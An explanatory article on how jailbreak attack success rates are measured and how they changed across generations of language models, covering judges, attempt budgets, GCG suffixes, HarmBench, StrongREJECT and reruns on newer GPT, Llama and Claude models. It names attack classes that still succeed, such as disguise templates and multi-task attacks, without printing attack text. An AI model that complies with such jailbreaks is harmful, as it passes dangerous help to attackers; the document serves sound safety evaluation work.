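# Jailbreak Success Rates Across Generations of AI Models

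## What an attack success rate is made of

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to do serious harm. Developers try to keep models from passing this information on by training them to refuse harmful requests, and some also run separate filters that scan users' messages and the model's replies. These measures are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

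Researchers test safeguards by attacking them. They collect harmful requests, apply a jailbreaking method to each, and count how often it works. The result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

An attack success rate of 20% means that one attack in five got a harmful answer. If safety training is improving, the rate should fall from one generation of models to the next. This is hard to check because the rate depends on both the model and the test, and different teams rarely run the same test.

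The word "attack" can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies usually count requests rather than individual tries. If an attacker tries the same request fifty times and one try works, the study records one success out of one, and the 49 failures are not counted.

### Five choices behind every rate

Measuring an attack success rate requires choosing five things: the harmful requests, the attack, the attempt budget (how many tries, or how much time or money, the attacker gets), the target (the bare model, or the full product with its filters), and the judge (the rule, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack).

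An invented example shows how much the number of tries and the use of a filter can change the rate. A researcher tests one attack on a model with 100 harmful requests, trying each request once. Each try has a 10% chance of working, so about ten succeed and the rate is 10%. The researcher then repeats the test on the same model with ten tries per request, and counts a request as a success if any try gets a harmful answer. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the rate rises to about 65%. With one try per request and a filter that stops eight of the ten harmful answers, the rate would be 2%.

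If each try has a chance *p* of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. They also gave 50 harmful requests, in plain words and with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. None succeeded on a single try. When they repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest automated judge counted as a success, and an informal check by hand put the share at 42%. This is one small, old model, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

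An attack success rate depends partly on which requests count as harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests based on companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed them and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, or how an adult website's subscription model works. Answering these breaks no reasonable rule, yet the original study scored such answers as successes. Only one of the ten requests on political activities asked for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Llama 2 7B had a 31% success rate on this set without any attack, and part of that rate came from answers to harmless questions.

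A static attack uses the same fixed text on every model, regardless of how the model replies. In an adaptive attack, a person or a second language model rewords the text in response to the target's replies. A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages in one conversation and may be static or adaptive. According to *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), studies of multi-turn attacks generally judge only the model's last reply.

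Most attacks have settings that can change their success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one adaptive attack in nine configurations against Mistral-7B, another small open model. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of requests succeeded in at least one configuration. Reporting only the 69% would therefore overstate how well the attack typically works and understate how exposed the model is to an attacker who tries all nine.

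The target includes the filters around a model and the settings it runs with. A filter may stop an answer that the model has already written, so a test through a company's public chatbot and a test on the bare model measure different things. Language models also choose each word partly at random, and an operator can adjust the amount of randomness. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised it in two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the rate over 49 tries climbed steadily. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before, and those chances added up over repeated tries.

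The choice of judge can change the attack success rate as much as any of the other choices. Nguyen and colleagues scored one well-known attack on Llama 2 with three automated judges and got rates of 34%, 4% and 18%. One of the judges followed the grading instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark.

### GCG and HarmBench

The well-known attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced in July 2023. Most jailbreaks until then were handmade: somebody thought up a scenario that led the model astray. GCG does the work by computation. It adds a string of text, a suffix, to the harmful request, and tunes the suffix to raise one quantity, the probability that the model's reply opens with agreement. In symbols, it minimises

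−log *p*(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The attack aims for a reply that opens with agreement, as a stand-in for the harmful answer an attacker wants. A harmful answer can take many forms, so aiming for one exact text would be too narrow. The team expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to answer, and it often did. But a reply can also open with agreement and then contain nothing useful, which is one reason the choice of judge matters so much for this attack.

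Computing the suffix requires access to the model's internals, so the team built its suffixes on open models. The team also wrote AdvBench, a set of requests that includes 500 harmful instructions. A single suffix tuned on 25 of these instructions worked on 98% of 100 others against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model, and on 84% against the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

The suffixes drew attention because they transferred to models they had not been tuned on. The team tuned them on open models, then sent them to the closed commercial models of the day, whose internals it could not see. Against those models the suffixes were static attacks. The table gives the success rates over 388 requests, first for the request alone and then with four suffixes, counting a success if any of the four worked.

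| Target | Request alone | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The number of attempts per prompt varies even within this table. The team checked eight answers per prompt for Google's PaLM 2 because its settings made its answers vary, but ran the GPT and Claude models with randomness turned off. The GPT figures may also partly reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs, since a suffix that works on one may well work on the other.

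Claude 2's safeguards worked well against these static suffixes, which succeeded only 2.1% of the time. Attacks that are adapted after failing can do much better. In the same paper, one author reworded the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most thirty seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. Zou and colleagues did not repeat this across the other commercial models, though they did get harmful output from Claude 2 by adding a preparatory exchange before the request.

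GCG became the standard attack for comparison, but the comparisons were not always fair. Later in 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method scored 89% on Llama 2 13B against GCG's 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the score for Huang's method was based on picking from 392 answers per request, while GCG's was based on one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

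Such mismatches were common by early 2024. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in the papers they surveyed. With the judge that looks for refusal phrases, changing the maximum length of the model's reply could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. They also found that AdvBench was repetitive, with only 58 distinct behaviours.

HarmBench was an attempt to standardise these choices. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 paired with an image, and tries to exclude requests that most people would make for innocent reasons. It tested 18 attacks on 33 models. Its judge, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for AdvBench's refusal-phrase check. A response counts as a success if it is a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, even if, for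 example, the code it contains has bugs. This rule is meant to separate compliance from ability, so that a model is not rated safe merely because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

On this test, a single GCG suffix tuned to work across many requests succeeded 21.2% of the time against the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% on the same model. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the large drop does not reflect an improvement in the model's safety.

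No attack in the comparison worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families, across six families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to break. The differences between families were large, and the team concluded that training data and methods matter far more than scale. The exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which the largest models complied with more often, probably because small models cannot recite the text. If newer models are harder to jailbreak, their size is unlikely to be the reason, at least based on evidence from models in this range.

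In HarmBench, the success rate against Claude 2 was below 5% for every attack, but Anthropic's interface included filters that the testers could not switch off, as did Google's for Gemini. As far as the testers knew, OpenAI's interface had no such filters. Comparing Claude 2 with GPT-4 therefore means comparing a model plus filters with a model alone.

### Two ways to draw a trend

HarmBench also compared two generations of the same model, GPT-4 from June 2023 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023. Handwritten jailbreaks circulating online succeeded 11.3% of the time on the older model and 2.6% on the newer one. The strongest attack on both models used prompts that a second language model had developed beforehand by testing them on GPT-4, and its success rate rose from 54.8% to 58.5%. The newer model was therefore either about four times as safe or slightly less safe, depending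 on the attack. When the second language model could adapt its prompts to each target, the rate fell from 43.0% to 36.4%.

A researcher who wants a trend over several generations can rerun old attacks on new models. Huang and colleagues, for example, use eleven published methods. Keeping the attacks the same means that a change in the success rate reflects a change in the model. But developers can train a model against a published attack, and the rate will then fall whether or not the model has become harder to jailbreak in other ways. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately trained a model to withstand GCG, and GCG's success rate was 5.5%, compared with 69.5% for a similar model without that training. Under an adaptive attack that works quite differently, the rates were 60.8% for the trained model and 66.5% for the other. Mazeika and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of attacks is a poor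 test of filters, since a filter may look robust only because nobody has yet designed an attack for it.

The alternative is to attack each model with the best methods of its time. This comes closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but the attack now changes along with the model, and usually the effort does too. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards together with the leading developers, follows this approach. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, single reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported a success rate of 100%, meaning the team had broken every frontier model it tested. Yet the attacks had become much harder to build. A rate of 100% for every model cannot show that change, so one has to measure the work that went into each attack.

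## How a response is judged a success

The judge that decides whether a response is a success can mistakenly count a harmless response as one (a false positive), which raises the attack success rate, or miss a harmful response (a false negative), which lowers it.

### From refusal phrases to human raters

The simplest judge searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. It is still attractive for large experiments because it is free, instant and always gives the same verdict on the same text. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses, with a language model as a second judge. Phrase matching mostly errs towards false positives, because a response can avoid every listed phrase and still be gibberish, off topic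 or an unusually worded refusal. It can also miss a success when the response apologises and then complies. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a phrase matcher agreed with the majority verdict of three experts only 62% of the time and counted 53.2% of the harmless responses as successes. A judge built on GPT-4 agreed with the experts 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

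A yes-or-no model judge is a language model that reads the request and the response and returns a single verdict. Some, like HarmBench's, are trained for the task, and others are general models given written instructions. The two types can err in opposite directions. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a trained judge caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the successes it reported were false. Three general models raised fewer false alarms on the whole, but caught from 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recently released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two target models.

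A judge can have high overall accuracy and still report many false successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. One set, released with the judge JailMeter, has 330 responses and no outright refusals. A yes-or-no judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench matched the human labels on 85.5% of them. But people had labelled only 73 of the 330 as successes, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

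A graded rubric replaces the single verdict with several smaller ones. The two best judges in Mu's comparison both work this way. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched human judgments on 92.3% and 95.2% of the responses in the two sets. StrongREJECT matched them on 89.5% and 93.0%. A rubric that rewards specific and convincing answers can give a high score to a confident answer that is wrong.

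A panel combines several judges. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, scores responses with a jury of trained safety models and general language models, and people spot-check the results. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the consortium set the original jury's thresholds to let as few harmful responses through as possible. Setting thresholds this way makes false positives more likely. In its 2026 benchmark, the consortium also found that its model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe.

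Researchers check other judges against human raters, but human raters are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three experts on 100 examples, and 88% for the best model judge. Researchers cannot show that an automated judge is more accurate than the labels they use to check it.

All the labeled responses in Mu's two sets came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, or from older models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges become less reliable on jailbroken responses and on responses from models they were not checked on. A judge that worked well on 2023 models may therefore misjudge responses from later ones.

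### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after failing to reproduce an earlier paper's result. That paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and it printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the same attack and read the full answers, they found nothing useful for making a bomb.

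The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. Every major developer its creators checked prohibits all six. The benchmark includes only requests that models at the time refused when asked directly, and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. The second condition makes responses easy to check and keeps the benchmark from spreading dangerous information.

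A language model then grades each response on whether it refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no), how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, and its score is their average, 0.625.

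To test the scoring, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 responses, produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models. They included Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse requests, because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three. The table compares several judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human raters' ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

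| Judge | Average over- or underrating | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's content filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, general model | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

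Phrase matching inflated the scores and also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks overcome refusal but make the answer worse, and they tested this with 37 jailbreaks. They first applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, which answers such requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in score had to come from the quality of the answer. They then applied the same jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower performance the most.

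HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, so its rate mainly measures a model's willingness to comply. StrongREJECT's score combines willingness with ability, so it will rise between generations if the new model refuses exactly as often as its predecessor but writes better answers.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested GCG and seven other attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the results with the three judges that gave such different rates for GCG: phrase matching, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

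When requests were translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, phrase matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the classifier 62.7% and the StrongREJECT-style judge 2.7%. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Vicuna's responses help explain the gap, because in 31 of 50 cases the model had only translated the request back into English.

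The StrongREJECT-style judge was not always the strictest. An attack that wraps requests in fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they could not tell which judge was right.

The number of tries also changed the ranking of the attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64%, and the fiction attack scored 32%. The team then cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five responses per request instead of one. The rewording attack fell to 16%, and the fiction attack rose to 66%. Both the number of searches and the number of responses changed for the rewording attack, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The team ran each test only once, on few requests, so the exact figures are less reliable than the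 size of the swings.

### Counting tries and counting cost

If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In practice, tries are rarely independent. For example, an adaptive attack uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Requests also differ in difficulty, and the 63% figure applies only if every request has the same 1% chance per try. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average chance per try is still 1%, but the success rate after 100 tries is also 1%.

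Real requests seem to fall between these extremes. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, generated ten responses to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open models and scored them from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five had at least one response scoring 0 and another scoring 1, and about a quarter had a gap of 0.75 or more between their highest and lowest scores. Some of this spread may come from the judge, which is itself a language model, but a single response is still a poor guide to what such a prompt can produce. Angell and colleagues therefore report both the average and the highest score over the ten responses.

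Repeated attempts also compound the judge's errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, an attack tried 50 times on each request would appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests, even if no response was harmful.

An attack that gets many tries should be compared with the plain request repeated just as often. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times with no jailbreak, at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

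Tries also differ in how much computation they take. One try with GCG involves testing 128 candidate suffixes on the model, while one try with a ready-made template takes a single response. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses rather than tries. They compare a model that complies on the first try with one that complies only on the tenth. With a budget of ten tries, the success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times the effort. For each model and attack, they plot the success rate against the computation used and read off the amount needed to reach 50%.

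The researchers tested three attacks on ten open models of at most 8 billion parameters, with up to ten tries per request. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the resources needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG, the more resource-intensive attack, but only 2.8-fold for templates. The templates' success rate after ten tries fell only from 99% to 94%.

Further training did not reliably help either. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, released a version from each stage of its training. The templates' success rate rose from 50% after the first round of training on example answers to 67% after the next round and 90% after the last. An attack that rewords requests succeeded less often on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training than on the original (75% against 98%), but GCG succeeded more often (67% against 36%). A test with only one of these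 attacks would have given a misleading picture of the safety training.

Computation is only a partial measure of effort because it leaves out the time people spend inventing a template, which may be the largest part of the work in a handmade attack. The team also did not test any large commercial models.

### Refusals and compliance without an attack

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. The success rate should therefore appear beside the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which shows how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness. It also needs a baseline, the share of harmful requests the model answers without a jailbreak. In Chu and colleagues' study, Vicuna had a baseline of 52%, so an attack that scored 55% on it would have added only 3 percentage points.

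MLCommons builds the baseline into its measure. Goel and colleagues introduced the resilience gap, which compares the same model on the same requests with and without an attack, using the same judge:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, using 264 requests and eleven attacks. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models but was negative for three of the five larger ones, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked.

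A negative gap can have causes other than robustness. The model may have failed to understand the altered request, or the judge may have made a mistake. The model may also have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, including harmless requests.

The gap between a model's safety scores with and without attacks can also mislead on its own. If one model's unsafe responses rise from 5% to 20% under attack and another's rise from 40% to 45%, the second model has the smaller gap but is far more dangerous. MLCommons therefore reports both scores alongside the gap.

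### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be valid, the two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must estimate it accurately. The team likens comparing rates of different kinds to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Adding patients would not fix that trial, just as adding requests would not make the best of 392 answers comparable with a single answer.

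The second condition can fail even when both models face an identical test. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

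The same judge can report different success rates for two models even if the true rate is 50% for both. If it catches 76% of real successes on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of failures, it reports a success rate of 46%. If it catches 90% on the second and wrongly flags 30%, it reports 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with a similar problem, in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for compliance. A new generation of models that declines requests in a new style could cause the same problem.

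There is still a good case for a simple rate. Using the same requests, attack and number of tries on successive models meets the first condition. People can check the second by labeling a sample of each model's responses. Once the judge's error rates are known, the equation above can be solved for the true rate, which is 50% for both models in the example.

Imperfect judges can still preserve the order of results. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares a rubric judge with a human rater on 250 responses to jailbreaks that use images. They agreed on only 80%, but using the human labels would have changed the success rates by at most about seven percentage points and left the main rankings the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who used one judge throughout, found that their models ranked in nearly the same order on two sets of requests. Errors of seven points could explain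 a fall from 20% to 15% between two generations, but not one from 80% to 5%.

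## The same attacks rerun on newer models

Most studies that rerun old attacks find lower success rates on newer models. The size of the drop depends heavily on which attacks the researchers pick, and in some cases a new model was easier to break than its predecessor.

### Evidence for a decline

Huang and colleagues ran their eleven methods on twelve models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. They used 60 harmful requests and a small version of their judge JailMeter, which counts an attack as successful only if the response fully answers the original request. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family.

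Part of this decline may come from how the team prepared the attacks. Some methods need a language model to develop the attack text, and the team used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini for this. Some of the attacks run on the newest models were therefore tuned on older ones, and attacks often work less well on models they weren't tuned on.

Small models can also have low attack success rates for reasons unrelated to safety. Many jailbreaks put the harmful request inside a complicated task with several steps. Huang and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow these instructions and produced something off topic, which JailMeter counts as a failed attack. Larger models can follow the instructions, so they can be more vulnerable once an attack gets past their refusal training. If a developer replaces a large model with a small one, the success rate may fall even if safety training hasn't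 improved.

For *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes code to run it, in 28 minutes on average. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks, and the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows the average success rate for five of the models.

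| Model | Release | Average over 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2025 | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 29.5% |

OpenAI's two models from 2025 resisted the attacks far better than its earlier ones. But Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, also released in 2025, was almost as easy to break as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak.

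Some attacks still work despite the low averages. Six of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but two versions of an attack that gives the model two tasks at once succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. Half of the attacks, including the one that reached 94% on GPT-5.1, never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. But an attack that hides the request in a multi-step puzzle worked on it 82% of the time.

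The kind of attack that works best can also change between generations. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the model's replies averaged a 71.5% success rate, and attacks that try many random variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed: adaptive attacks averaged 26.8% and random variants 50.9%. A study using only adaptive attacks would have found a large improvement in safety, while one using only random variants would have found a slight decline.

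Fang and colleagues' collection probably exaggerates how vulnerable GPT-4o is compared with other models. They chose 30 attacks from published papers, and for 28 of them the published result they reproduced was on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work on the models available at the time, so many of these attacks work especially well on GPT-4o.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks on six models, using 100 harmful requests and HarmBench's judge. They included GCG suffixes and other older attacks that Fang and colleagues left out. The 19 success rates average 79% on GPT-3.5, almost the same as in the other study, but only 31% on GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore appears to have made great progress between the two models against this collection of attacks, but hardly any against the one Fang and colleagues used.

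### How the old public attacks do now

Luo and Han also show how well the best-known attacks from 2023 work on newer models. The table compares three kinds of these attacks with making the plain request the same number of times. A request counts as a success if any try worked. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model from Anthropic.

| Attack | Tries per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
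| Plain request | 15 | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Plain request | 5 | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Persona templates (best of three) | 5 | 64% | 0% | 1% |
| Plain request | 36 | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Disguise templates (best of four) | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

GCG suffixes built on other models are much less effective than they were. They still roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o, but on Claude Sonnet 4 they did no better than the plain request. Persona templates, which tell the model to play a character without rules, still succeeded more often than the plain request on GPT-3.5, but less often on the two newer models. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers have trained newer models against these fixed personas.

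The best disguise template, which presents the harmful request as a different kind of task, remained very effective even though it is a static attack with fixed text. Another attack in GCG's class, built with access to other models' internals, still reached a 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, but only 9% on GPT-4o.

Suffixes had even lower success rates on slightly later models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The study tuned GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success rates were much higher on larger Qwen models, at up to about a third. The study tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so its rates are only indirect evidence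 of how often suffixes get models to comply with harmful requests.

Someone with a model's weights can avoid the transfer problem by tuning a new suffix on that model. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) did this with open models and found that GCG worked less well on larger ones, whereas HarmBench had found no link between size and robustness. In the 2025 tests, requests for harmful code got through more often than other harmful requests at every model size.

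Success rates did not fall in every model family. Of Luo and Han's 19 attacks, 14 worked better on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, four worked less well, and one succeeded on every request to both. The average success rate rose from 39% to 57%. One well-known persona template rose from 8% to 57%, and even the plain request, repeated 15 times, rose from 7% to 22%. Huang and colleagues found a downward trend across four Llama models, but that trend could still include a rise between two of them.

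### Three successive Claude models

The same thing can happen between closely related models from one developer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety.

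All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, which is adaptive, a second language model writes several versions of a prompt, then keeps and refines the most promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, the second model rewrites the request once to make it sound more acceptable, without feedback from the target.

An automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies reviewed them. A response counted as a success only if at least four of the five models rated it harmful. The panel did not review any successes that the scorer missed, so the true rates may be higher. The table gives the results under this rule, followed by results under looser and stricter rules and with unanswered prompts removed.

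| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Combined, one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Combined, all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

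The combined rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled in Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but a slightly lower one when one or two were enough.

Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. When empty replies are excluded, the three models' attack success rates for tree search are much closer together, but the gap for persuasion remains large. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from declining to reply. However, an empty reply still keeps harmful information from the attacker. The models also left different prompts unanswered, so the filtered rates don't compare them on the same prompts.

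Changes in the attack setup also complicate the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer version of Alibaba's Qwen to write the attacks and a different scorer to guide the tree search. A better attacker could raise the success rate even if Fable 5.1 were just as safe as Fable 5.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole change. First, a stronger attacker should help both kinds of attack about equally, but the success rate for persuasion rose 18-fold while the rate for tree search less than doubled. Second, the success rate for tree search on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Third, the two attackers are both versions of Qwen and are similar in size, with 32 and 27 billion parameters. The first reason is open to doubt because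 one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a stronger attacker could help it more than tree search. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. He treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size.

The models are weak in different areas, which the overall rates don't show. A developer can evidently fix one weakness while another grows. For cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.24% on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was the safest of the three models overall but the worst of them on misinformation, at 21.7%.

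Franco also tried six kinds of static template, including ciphers, role play and requests split into pieces, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The success rate per request would be higher if every success involved a different request, but still at most about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco did not run the templates on Fable 5.1.

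### Other tests of the Claude series

0DIN, which promotes its own jailbreak scanner, found 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. This also suggests a large improvement, but the last number is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, before the testing was complete.

Anthropic's own test results, published in the system card (a safety report) for Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1, fit Franco's finding that the newer release was not safer in every respect. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several messages. These tests cover harmful requests in general rather than jailbreaks specifically. The results also depend on whether the model has the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its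 claude.ai website, which improved its handling of harmful requests.

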